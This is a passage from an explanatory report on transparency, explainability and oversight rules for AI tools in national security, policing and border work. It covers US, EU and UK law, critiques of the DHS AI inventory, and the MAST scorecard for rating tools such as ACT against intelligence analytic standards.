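| Steerable | Its internal behaviour can be shaped to pursue given objectives | Developers can make it give more weight to threats against schools |
| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Staff notice when it starts missing threats, and switch it off |

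The public text does not require anyone to explain a result to an operator, an overseer or the person affected, and the words "explain" and "transparency" do not appear in it. The neural network that gave the rifle message a score of 0.93 could meet all four definitions even if nobody could say why the message scored so high. An agency may find that it needs explanations to control a system, for instance to discover why the tool has begun missing threats, but it would then be choosing explanations as a way to comply.

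NSPM-11 requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use, and it forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. It also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a person visited by agents cannot use it to demand an answer.

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents two former officials' assessments of this approach. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes a system that meets the standard as secure, tested before deployment, monitored in use and "severable the moment it goes wrong". He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than the White House admits, but doubts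 whether people will trust this administration to carry it out. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. At the time of all three assessments, the framework's detailed rules had not yet been issued.

### The documents due in September and October

NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB's director 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy governing AI in national security systems. That policy should match the civilian rules, including M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If the drafters follow this instruction closely, duties such as impact assessment could apply to intelligence systems again. The same deadline applied to a classified annex, which could contain duties that are not in the public text.

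The Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standardised testing methods to two White House officials for review before publication "where appropriate". An agency could meet that deadline without publishing anything.

It is unclear whether the governance policy or the testing methods have appeared. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* describes a presidential memorandum, issued a week after NSPM-11, that re-established the committee responsible for the governance policy. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent executive order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. A search for "AI governance policy" could therefore miss the policy that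 NSPM-11 ordered.

Until the new policy takes effect, national security systems are outside M-25-21 and no longer have the government-wide framework written for them under NSM-25. Agencies must still follow the Constitution, privacy law and their own directives, and analysts' reports must still meet ICD 203.

### The older ethics principles

The intelligence community and the Pentagon each adopted AI ethics principles in 2020. In its principles, the intelligence community promised appropriate transparency to the public and to the people who use its products, within the limits of security and law. It also issued an accompanying framework with questions for staff, including how well users and overseers could understand a system's results.

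The Pentagon's principles say AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" meant that relevant staff should understand the technology and how it was developed, and that methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. This is closer to a duty to explain than anything in NSPM-11, but it covers how people build and operate a system and doesn't require a reason for each target.

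The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention either set of principles, so it neither expressly withdraws nor reaffirms them. It cancels guidance "associated" with NSM-25, but the principles are older than that memorandum, so this does not obviously cancel them. However, agencies must revise all relevant policies to match NSPM-11, so an agency that relies on the principles should check its own current policy.

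The relevant Pentagon document is its directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version incorporated the ethics principles, and NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September already requires a more limited form of traceability. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. These records help investigators find the cause of a software fault, but they are of little use to a commander's staff who want to know why a system picked out a particular vehicle.

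### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them. So if an intelligence service lends its face-matching tool to the police for a robbery inquiry, even briefly, the Act covers that use. But each member state remains responsible for its own national security, and the government claiming the exclusion is usually the first to judge whether it applies.

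The Act still covers police and border uses, and classes many of them as high-risk. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering its accuracy and limits. Developers owe these duties to that organisation, even if the public never hears of the system.

Most of the EU database of high-risk AI systems is public, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and designated national authorities can read. Developers don't have to include in these entries the short description of the system's data and operating logic that the Act requires in public ones, so an authority that wants to know how a border tool works has to ask for the technical file.

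The Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain clearly what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision.

A border force could satisfy this right without disclosing the model's calculation. It could explain that the system proposed a match with a wanted person, that an officer compared the two photographs, and that she refused entry because she agreed with the match. National or EU law can restrict even this explanation, for example to protect an investigation. The right does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, because they fall outside the Act entirely.

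The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including police and border uses, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it will probably not apply until the same date. A lawyer should confirm that reading before an agency relies on it.

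### The Council of Europe and Britain

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention calls for transparency and oversight suited to the risks, and for people affected by a system to get enough information to challenge decisions. A state does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It binds only countries that ratify it, so the first thing to check is whether the relevant country has.

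Britain relies more on publication. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The requirement is government policy, not an Act of Parliament. The standard's exemptions broadly follow the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which does not apply to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. Departments covered by the Act can withhold information to safeguard national security, but they generally have to weigh the public interest first. A department that withholds a record is still responsible for testing the tool.

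The part of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 written for the intelligence services entitles a person to know the reasoning behind data processing when a service applies the results to them. The service can refuse where national security requires it, and a minister can sign a certificate to support the refusal. A person also has to suspect the processing happened before they can ask about it. Few people are likely to get an answer this way, but the service at least has to decide whether secrecy is necessary instead of assuming it.

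### The DHS inventory as a test of disclosure

DHS does a lot of security work but still has to publish an AI inventory, which makes the inventory a good test of what these rules achieve. The January 2026 edition listed more than 200 uses, nearly 37% more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Much of the growth came from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country.

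In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration. Their October analysis found too little detail for the public to assess the risks and effects of particular systems, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center and regularly criticises the department.

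EconoTimes also reports an apparently opposite finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO concluded in February that the January inventory contained the required information, but this does not show that the information was useful.

The entry for Mobile Fortify shows how an agency can answer a question but reveal little. ICE officers use this phone app to photograph someone and look for a match in government records. When asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no monitoring results or error rate. It does disclose that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

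That last disclosure is valuable. The inventory also gave the first official confirmation of the app's supplier, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Readers now know whom to ask for test results, even if nobody has published them. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that the app misidentified one woman twice during a raid. That case is a good reason to ask for the app's error rate, though it cannot establish the rate by itself.

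According to EconoTimes, an earlier inspector general's audit found 66 AI uses that DHS had recorded internally but left out of public reporting without formal justification. Lawfare describes records obtained through litigation that indicate ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Some omissions may have been lawful, but without a recorded reason, outsiders cannot distinguish those from oversights.

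In the inventory update, which FedScoop reported in July, months after OMB's April deadline, CBP changed a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. Bowman complained that the department gives the least explanation for the decisions that need it most. DHS did give a reason for downgrading a visa database with face recognition, saying that its outputs were not a principal basis for any decision.

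The department has used the same reasoning for ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from records so that ICE officers can find people. Officers review each lead before acting, so DHS says the output is not a principal basis for their actions. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this kind of defence a fallacy. She works for Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the department, but her objection is a good one. If an officer chooses a house because ELITE gave the address a high confidence score, he has based his decision on the output even though he reviewed it. If human review were enough to avoid the high-impact label, an agency could avoid it for almost any system by adding a confirmation step.

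A better test is whether the agency would probably have taken the same action without the output. If not, the output was a principal basis for the action in any ordinary sense, no matter how many people approved it.

### The reasons for exemptions, and the replies

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Training data, for example, can reveal which informants or intercepted channels an agency relies on. Critics can reply, mostly correctly, that this justifies hiding the data from the public but not skipping the tests or hiding the results from a cleared inspector. But test results can also reveal sources. If an agency publishes its translation tool's accuracy on a rare dialect, speakers of that dialect may conclude that someone has been recording them. An overall error rate is usually safer to publish than a breakdown by language.

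Agencies also have reason to keep their methods secret, because an adversary who learns them may copy or attack them. This argument for secrecy has weakened as agencies have bought more of their AI from companies. As Nguyen and Horowitz discuss, national security agencies now depend on technology that they neither built nor control, and its makers often advertise what it does. The model itself is less likely to be secret than where an agency uses it and on whom. Naming a supplier still carries some risk, since a hostile service then knows which company to hack.

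The argument about evasion depends on what the agency discloses. The smuggler needs the points table to know that he should avoid the word "tonight". He gains much less from learning that the tool exists, which law authorises it and how often it is wrong. Evasion is also easier with some tools than others. A person can change his vocabulary more easily than his face, although he can cover his face or avoid the camera. An agency can therefore defend keeping a face-matching threshold secret more easily than it can defend hiding its use of face matching.

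Critics also point to the harms of secrecy. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* warns that unreliable or misused tools can expose more people to detention, unfair scrutiny and restricted travel. The official who decides that a test result is too sensitive to release may also be the one a bad result would embarrass. This is a strong reason for somebody outside the programme to check each exemption, though it doesn't defeat the case for secrecy. The agency should also have to say which harm it fears and which part of the record would cause it, because a general appeal to national security is too broad to check.

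### One face-matching tool in three agencies

Suppose an intelligence service, a border police force and a civilian benefits agency buy the same tool, which compares a photograph with a gallery and returns the five most similar faces, each with a score. The intelligence service uses it to identify a man meeting a foreign agent, the border police to look for wanted travellers, and the benefits agency to find people claiming under two names. The table shows the rules that would normally apply.

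| User | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | Outside M-25-21 as a national security system; NSPM-11 requires testing; no public entry | Outside the AI Act if the use is exclusively for national security | No public record; a right to the reasoning, which the service can refuse on national security grounds |
| Border police | Public inventory entry; high-impact duties if the match is a principal basis for action, unless waived | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027; non-public registration; a right to an explanation that other law can restrict | Public record expected, with sensitive details or the whole record withheld where an exemption applies |
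| Benefits agency | Public inventory entry; high-impact duties, including appeals, if a match can stop payments | Probably high-risk if matches affect eligibility; public registration and a right to an explanation | Public record expected |

A small change in use can change which rules apply. At a European border gate, a tool that only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport photograph falls outside the Act's high-risk categories for biometric identification. The same software becomes high-risk when it searches the queue for people on a watchlist. The border rules also apply when an intelligence service passes its tool to the border force for ordinary immigration checks.

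When agencies share a system, it is also harder to say which one must test it. With Mobile Fortify, CBP runs the matching system and ICE acts on the matches. If an overseer asks only ICE for an error rate, ICE may reply that it doesn't evaluate the models. If the overseer asks only CBP, the figures may come from airport gates, where people stand still in good light. The overseer needs results for photographs taken on the street, and one of the two agencies has to be responsible for producing them.

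The intelligence service has the fewest public duties, but it would be unwise for it to do the least testing. It could start with the benefits agency's results. Such sharing may become common, since FedScoop reports that DHS now has to offer its custom-built models to other agencies. Bowman worries that an office will use a model reviewed for one mission in another, where the original privacy and civil rights analysis may no longer hold. The accuracy figures may not hold either. The benefits agency might have tested the tool on posed photographs and a gallery of 50,000 claimants. The intelligence service has a blurred picture taken across a street and a gallery of 20 million, which gives the tool 400 times as many chances to find a stranger who looks like the man at the meeting.

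## Scoring a system against the nine analytic standards, and deciding which it may skip

An intelligence service may owe the public very little information about its face-matching tool, but its analysts' reports still have to meet the nine analytic standards in ICD 203. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) turned the 2019 proposal to judge machine output by the same standards into a scorecard, MAST, which rates an AI system from 0 to 3 on each one. Filling in the scorecard is fairly easy, but deciding whether a tool that scores 0 on a standard can still be used is harder and depends mostly on what people do with the tool's output.

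### The nine standards in plain words

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), also sets broader requirements such as timeliness, but MAST uses only the nine standards. The table restates each standard in plain words and gives an example of what might satisfy it in the tool that flagged the rifle message.

| Standard | What an analyst's report must do | What might satisfy it in the message tool |
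|---|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | A note of where the message came from and which messages the developers trained the tool on |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of a judgement and explain what makes it uncertain | The share of flags at this score that proved correct in tests |
| 3. Distinguishing | Keep reported facts apart from assumptions and judgements | The sender's words in one place and the label "urgent" in another |
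| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations | A second reading, such as a props manager on his way to a film studio |
| 5. Relevance | Address what the reader needs and what follows from the judgement | A ranking by how soon somebody has to act |
| 6. Argument | Lead with a clear message and support it with evidence and coherent reasoning | A display of how the words led to the flag |
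| 7. Consistency | State whether the judgement has changed since earlier reports, and why | A note that the score rose after a second message, or after a software update |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement the information allows, and express it clearly | Flags on urgent messages and few others |
| 9. Visuals | Use images, maps or charts where they make the analysis clearer | The word "tonight" highlighted in the text |

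Analysts have some freedom in applying the standards, because the directive requires them to consider a product's purpose, sources, production timeline and customers. For instance, a daily crisis report must mention changes in judgement but need not confirm that everything else is the same. Alternatives matter most when the uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have serious effects. An analyst still may not leave out her sources because she is busy. The directive does not apply to purely law enforcement information, so a police force that scored its message tool this way would do so voluntarily.

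The public text of the nine standards dates from 2015. Technical amendments in December 2022 and June 2023 covered yearly training and the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints. There is no public sign of a revision since 2024. ODNI's public *Intelligence Community Directives* page still lists ICD 203, but the page is archived and carries a notice that the community's policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction". Anyone applying the directive should check the current version inside their own agency.

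ODNI has changed the rules around ICD 203 more than the directive itself. It has issued a standard on how reports should describe and cite publicly and commercially available information, which MeriTalk reports was partly a response to the growing usefulness of AI. More importantly, it has issued a separate directive on AI, ICD 505. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as that directive is titled, requires agencies, "when relevant", to design and deploy AI so that their staff can adhere to ICD 203. A tool therefore has to let a person meet the standards, but it need not meet all nine itself. Parts of ICD 505 rest on the now-replaced NSM-25, but this duty rests on ICD 203.

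### The directive's words for probability

An analyst who expresses a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms.

| Range | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
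| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

An analyst must not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because the likelihood concerns the event and the confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. She might judge an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on a single informant.

The correct term for the chance that the rifle message is urgent would be "likely", because only six in ten such flags proved right in tests, and even that term holds only if the message resembles those in the tests. A designer might mistake the message's score of 0.93 for a 93% chance and print "very likely" beside it.

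In 2019 Blasch and colleagues suggested standard wording for AI output that would give a result's probability, its sources, and a confidence percentage. Naming the sources is useful. The percentage is riskier, because confidence in the directive's sense depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence, and a system can't determine those from its own score alone.

Some analysts find the scale too fine. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief article by a former analyst, proposes four bands instead of seven. The analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the official scale. That scale's five middle bands are 10 to 25 percentage points wide, so the complaint that analysts must judge to within five points is overstated. The analyst also asked ChatGPT how likely a peace deal between Russia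 and Ukraine was, and it answered "Possible (30–50%)", using the proposed bands. A language model can produce a well-formed probability whether or not anyone has tested its forecasts. If analysts seldom use the official terms and an AI tool always does, readers may assume the tool's output is more careful.

### How MAST turns the standards into scores

Blasch and colleagues adapted a form that the Department of Homeland Security uses to evaluate human analysis. For each of the nine standards, the person scoring a system looks at what the system shows its users and at any documents supplied with it. Useful documents include a datasheet describing the data, a model card describing the type of model and its built-in assumptions, and a factsheet stating the system's purpose.

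She then gives a rating of 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent). A 3 means the system can meet the standard, and a 0 means it provides nothing towards it. She writes how she arrived at the rating beside it. MAST also connects each standard to a stage of development, so developers can tell from a low score whether to work on the data, the model or the finished product.

Blasch and colleagues illustrate the ratings with a tool that groups reports by topic and summarises them. The tool would get a "good" on the distinguishing standard if it stated how many reports each summary was based on, linked to those reports and came with all three documents. It would do poorly on the alternatives standard if the data were noisy or thin enough to call for other topics, titles or summaries and it offered none.

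That last condition matters because MAST has no rating for "not applicable". A 0 can mean either that the system failed to provide something its users needed or that they never needed it. Removing a standard from the total would also hide this difference. A system with 17 out of 27 points scores 63%, but if its makers declare one zero irrelevant, it scores 17 out of 24, or 71%, without having improved. It is better to leave the 0 in place and record separately why it is acceptable.

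In their scorecard, Blasch and colleagues also say that sourcing, alternatives and accuracy promote transparency, and that the other six standards promote explainability. They don't argue for this division, and it only partly fits the ordinary meaning of the words. Sourcing and accuracy fit under transparency because they concern what a system is and how well it performs. But alternatives are closer to explanation, because an operator who learns what else a particular message could mean has learnt something about the reasons for one result. Uncertainty is grouped under explainability, but it includes error rates, which are closer to transparency.

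### ACT, line by line

The main worked example is a tool called Association of Chats to Tracks, or ACT. People watching a site type short chat messages about what they see, while software follows moving objects on video and records the path, or track, of each. ACT links the messages to the tracks, so if someone types "white van stopped at north gate", it attaches the message to the track it identifies as the van's. The table gives the scores and the evidence Blasch and colleagues recorded for each.

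| Standard | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | 3 | Information on credibility and relevance, and the data, are available |
| 2. Uncertainty | 2 | Gives details of the site and clarifies chat terms |
| 3. Distinguishing | 1 | Trained to associate key words with objects, behaviours and events |
| 4. Alternatives | 0 | No summary of alternatives |
| 5. Relevance | 2 | Designed for a specific user need |
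| 6. Argument | 2 | Matches messages and tracks through associations between words |
| 7. Consistency | 2 | Several case studies gave similar results |
| 8. Accuracy | 3 | Users can check timing, likelihood and accuracy by eye |
| 9. Visuals | 2 | Developers tested the display with operators |

ACT scores 17 out of 27, with 6 of the 9 points for transparency and 11 of the 18 for explainability. Blasch and colleagues nevertheless call it "both transparent and able to explain its results". They accept its 0 for alternatives because ACT supports real-time reporting, which leaves little time to provide options, and they conclude that not every standard is applicable or necessary in every case.

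The paper calls ACT transparent, but ACT scores 0, the lowest possible rating, on alternatives, one of the three standards the paper classes under transparency. The claim makes sense only if "transparent" means transparent enough for this use. ACT scores 3 on both sourcing and accuracy, which may well be enough for someone watching a gate. If alternatives belong under explanation instead, ACT's transparency looks better and its explanations look worse, because the operator learns which track ACT chose but not which other track came close.

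ACT can leave alternative tracks off the display because the operator has limited time to read, but that is hardly a reason not to store them. The computer could save the second and third most likely tracks, which the operator could ignore during her shift and an investigator could open the next day.

The evidence for some of the other scores is thin too. In 2019 Blasch and colleagues wrote that accuracy should involve precision and recall. For ACT, precision would be the share of its links that are right, and recall the share of the true links that it finds. The scorecard gives neither figure. ACT gets a 3 for accuracy because a user can check a link against the video, which is useful but does not show how often the links are right. Its 2 for consistency is based on similar results in several case studies, but these do not show that it meets the ICD 203 standard, which requires an analyst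 to explain changes from earlier judgements.

### Two tools with the same scorecard

WATCHMAN, which searches and combines years of documents, news, social media and imagery about a region, scores 25. It loses one point on uncertainty, because people have to enter the human part of the uncertainty by hand, and one on accuracy. It gets a 3 on alternatives for providing its "top 20 assessments".

That 3 seems generous, because the directive requires assessing plausible competing hypotheses, including their assumptions and likelihood, and identifying indicators that would make one of them more or less likely. Twenty ranked results might all be versions of the same hypothesis. WATCHMAN also gets a 3 for visuals, partly because its diagram of links saves readers from sifting through text. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, warns that very good visuals can convey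 more certainty than the intelligence supports. A feature that earns a tool points on one standard could therefore make it worse at meeting another.

MIDAT, the Multi-INT Data Association Tool, combines vetted documents such as situation reports with chat and human reporting to help analysts follow events like an uprising or a disaster. Blasch and colleagues write that it did well and scored mostly "fair", although "fair" is only a 1 on their scale. It did poorly on alternatives, and this time they warn that the weakness may prevent deployment, depending on the context and the user. The warning begins "Like Use Case 1", which is ACT, so they seem to think the weakness could also prevent ACT's deployment for other users.

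The paper calls all three scorecards notional. Blasch and colleagues chose the ratings themselves, using published accounts of user testing, and Blasch is the first author of a paper they cite to describe WATCHMAN. The examples demonstrate well how to fill in the card, but they are weak evidence that WATCHMAN is better than ACT. None of them shows that operators make better decisions with a high-scoring tool, which would have to be tested in an experiment.

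### Why a total misleads

ACT's 17 points could describe a very different tool. The right-hand column below is a made-up search tool that also scores 17.

| Standard | ACT | WATCHMAN | Made-up tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Uncertainty | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Distinguishing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Alternatives | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Relevance | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6. Argument | 2 | 3 | 2 |
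| 7. Consistency | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 8. Accuracy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9. Visuals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **17** | **25** | **17** |

The hypothetical tool offers excellent alternatives and attractive charts, but nobody can find out where its information came from, and its judgements are often unclear or wrong. Its missing sources are a more serious gap than ACT's missing alternatives, because an analyst can think of alternatives herself but cannot supply the tool's sources. The total score counts both gaps equally because every standard has the same weight, so a 3 for charts can offset a 0 for sources.

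Weights would help a little, but an agency would have to choose new ones for each use, since visuals matter more on a watch floor than in a written report. If the scores were multiplied instead of added, any single 0 would make the total 0. This would happen to ACT, and also to a translation tool that had no use for charts. The most practical method is to set a minimum for each standard before scoring the system. For live monitoring, an agency might require a 3 on accuracy and nothing on alternatives. For written assessments, it might require at least a 2 on both distinguishing and alternatives. ACT would pass for monitoring and fail for assessments, which is far more informative than a total of 17.

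Blasch and colleagues suggest that a new user who sees a card with most of its ratings certified could reasonably trust the tool to meet their needs. This is too optimistic, because the missing ratings may be the ones that matter for that user's work.

### How reliable the ratings are

Even a single score is less exact than it looks. ODNI has its own rating scale for human reports, also running from poor to excellent, with 26 pages of guidance. In tests of the scale, individual raters agreed poorly with each other, but the combined ratings of three people working independently were reasonably reliable. In ODNI's own procedure, two people agree on each rating and explain it in written comments, and a third checks their work. The published MAST examples give only a short phrase for each score, so another team could easily reach different numbers from the same evidence.

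Some of the difficulty in scoring comes from the standards themselves. Standard 1 covers sources, data and methods together, so a report can describe two of them carefully and omit the third. ACT's score of 3 for sourcing is based on the data and their credibility, with no mention of methods. Standards 4 and 6 overlap, because a good argument for one explanation usually has to address the alternatives. A system that offers no alternatives might therefore lose points under both standards, or only under the one the rater prefers.

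A tired rater may also reward the signs of good work over the work itself, because they are quicker to check. Seeing that a tool has a box marked "assumptions" takes a second, but judging whether the right assumptions are in it takes much longer. Developers who know the scorecard can add the box to gain marks. Accuracy is especially easy to misread. ODNI's scale for human reports rates standard 8 by whether a judgement is unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, which mostly measures how plainly the analyst has committed to it. A high mark for "accuracy" on either scale does not necessarily mean a low error rate.

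An agency can reduce these problems by having at least three people who didn't build the system score it separately, including someone who will use it. They should write down what they saw for each standard and compare notes before agreeing on a score. If one gives ACT a 3 for accuracy and another gives it a 1, their reasons will probably be more useful than an average of 2.

### Deciding whether a tool may skip a standard

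Blasch and colleagues leave it to the end user to decide what level of performance is acceptable. They point out that making a system more transparent can cost time and money, complicate the screen and slow the system down. Those are fair reasons to allow some zeros. But users who badly want a tool will tend to find its gaps acceptable, so they need something firmer than their own preference. Four questions cover most of what matters:

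1. Does the tool's function call for this standard?
2. If it does, who else supplies what the tool leaves out?
3. Can the output enter a finished report without a check?
4. Who records the waiver, and what would end it?

A translation tool needs to show alternatives when a word is ambiguous, but it doesn't need to address policy implications, because its function is to translate documents into English. Evaluators should decide which standards apply by looking at how the tool is actually used, since sellers usually describe its function in their brochures in whatever way suits them.

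If the function requires a standard that the system doesn't meet, a person or another system has to meet it before anyone relies on the output. The agency should be able to name that person and show that she has the information and time to do so. "The analyst will consider alternatives" is a poor answer if she sees 400 results an hour, or if she can't see the material behind them.

A finished report has to meet ICD 203 whatever tools went into it. If a tool's output can reach the report unchecked, the report will fall short wherever the tool does. The agency then has to improve the tool, add a check, or show that the report doesn't need to meet the standard in question. Urgency alone doesn't justify skipping a standard, because the directive requires analysis to be timely as well as to meet the tradecraft standards.

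There is no official form for excusing a tool from one of the nine standards, partly because MAST is a proposal and not a legal requirement. ODNI's ICD 505 offers a model. It allows agencies to waive minimum risk practices, but they must report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days and keep an inventory. The record of an exemption should include a name, a reason and an end date, as waivers do under the civilian rules, and should also state the use it covers. The person who signs it should be responsible for the operation that uses the tool, and preferably not for the budget that paid for it.

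### When ACT's links go into an assessment

In live monitoring, ACT passes this test. Its function is to direct an operator's eyes to the right object within seconds, and a list of other candidates would mostly get in her way. She can find alternatives herself by looking at the video, which would show her both vans if two white ones were at the gate. The link appears only on her screen, and her supervisor can sign a short note allowing ACT to run without alternatives at this site as long as the operator can see the video. Whether she may order guards to stop the van because of the link is a separate question, which depends on test results as well as explanations.

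Suppose six messages over three weeks report a white van at the north gate. Each time, ACT attaches the message to a track that later passes slowly along the back fence. An analyst searching the archive finds the six links and writes that someone is probably studying the fence to prepare for an attack.

| Question | Live monitoring | Intelligence assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function call for alternatives? | Barely; the operator needs one object to look at | Yes; the judgement depends on ruling out other vehicles and other motives |
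| Who supplies them? | The operator, by looking at the video | Nobody, unless the analyst replays the recordings |
| Can the output enter a finished report unchecked? | No | Yes, as six entries in a database |
| Who records the waiver? | The supervisor, for this site and this use | Nobody; the existing note does not cover the archive |

The software and its score of 0 for alternatives are unchanged, but that score is no longer acceptable. Small errors also add up. If each link had a 90% chance of being right, and mistakes were independent, the chance that all six were right would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. In the directive's terms, a tool that is "very likely" right about one message has only a "roughly even chance" of being right about all six. The 90% is an assumption, since ACT's scorecard gives no error rate. Real mistakes may not be independent either, since a delivery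 van that calls every evening could mislead the system in the same way each time.

The change of use also affects other scores. ACT got its 3 for accuracy because users could check the links by eye, but the analyst isn't looking at the video. Its 1 for distinguishing becomes more serious. If ACT's list of key words turned "stopped" into a behaviour such as "loitering", the archive may show the analyst an interpretation that the person at the gate never made. An agency should therefore score a system again for each new use. ICD 505 supports this, since it requires agencies to have a process for approving AI for reuse as well as first use.

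The agency could close the gap in ACT by having the developers store and display the runner-up tracks. Or the analyst could replay six short recordings, check each link and set out the innocent explanations herself. Her report would then meet standard 4, although the tool still would not. She can do this only if the recordings still exist. If the site deletes its video after seven days, she can no longer check most of the six links, and she should say so in the report or leave those links out.

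### Whether AI can meet standards 3 and 4, and who owns the analysis

ACT only links things, but a tool that writes text could in principle supply the distinctions and alternatives itself. Gerald McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, considered what this would take in the 2024 Belfer Center paper. He chose standards 3 and 4 because they seemed the easiest to test with a simple tool and a sample of data.

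His example is a surveillance report on someone suspected of espionage. The team saw the man drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the side of the road. A tool that meets standard 3 would have to report those facts in the team's own words and link to the original. It could add that such driving may indicate an attempt to shake off surveillance, but only as a separate statement, citing a source that describes how people do this. A tool that wrote that the man "drove evasively" would fail, because the reader could no longer tell what the team saw from what the tool inferred. The tool would also have to stay consistent while taking in new facts. If a later report established that somebody else was driving, the conclusion about the suspect would have to change.

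For standard 4, the tool would need to give a plausible alternative explanation that meets all the same conditions, such as the driver being lost. It would also have to identify the evidence or assumption that made this explanation less convincing than evasion.

McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to meet both standards, but he set out criteria and reported no test results. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and few people now doubt that they can write a neat paragraph of alternatives. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can also test competing hypotheses at scale, which used to take analysts much time. If so, lack of time will be a weaker justification for a score of 0 on standard 4.

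A model can still produce what looks like analysis of alternatives on request without having considered any. After concluding that the man was evading surveillance, it can write that he might have been lost, even if that possibility had no influence on the conclusion. A reviewer could test for this by adding evidence for the alternative, such as a call in which the man asks for directions, and checking whether the main judgement changes.

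McMahon is also concerned about analysts' ownership of their judgements, and cites studies in which office workers using AI let its judgement replace their own. He therefore proposed adding a passage to ICD 203 requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. ICD 203 has no such passage, but ICD 505, signed seven months after his paper, covers much of what he proposed. It keeps staff responsible for analysis derived from AI and requires that they be able to review, challenge and reject a system's recommendations. The Cipher Brief piece proposes extending the standards to cover the data given to an AI tool, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model.

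Responsibility is hard to exercise when people don't know a machine was involved. McMahon points out that an analyst may be unaware that an AI tool produced the findings she relies on. The six links in the archive could look like entries a colleague typed. ICD 505 requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. For ACT, this would mean marking each link as machine-made when the system stores it, so that the analyst who opens the archive three weeks later knows she has six recordings to check.

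## Choosing a form of explanation

The analyst who finds ACT's six links in the archive knows that software made them, but not why it picked those tracks. The developers could show her the words each link depended on, the runner-up track, the original video, a percentage, or a paragraph of reasons. Each would give her different information and could fail in a different way.

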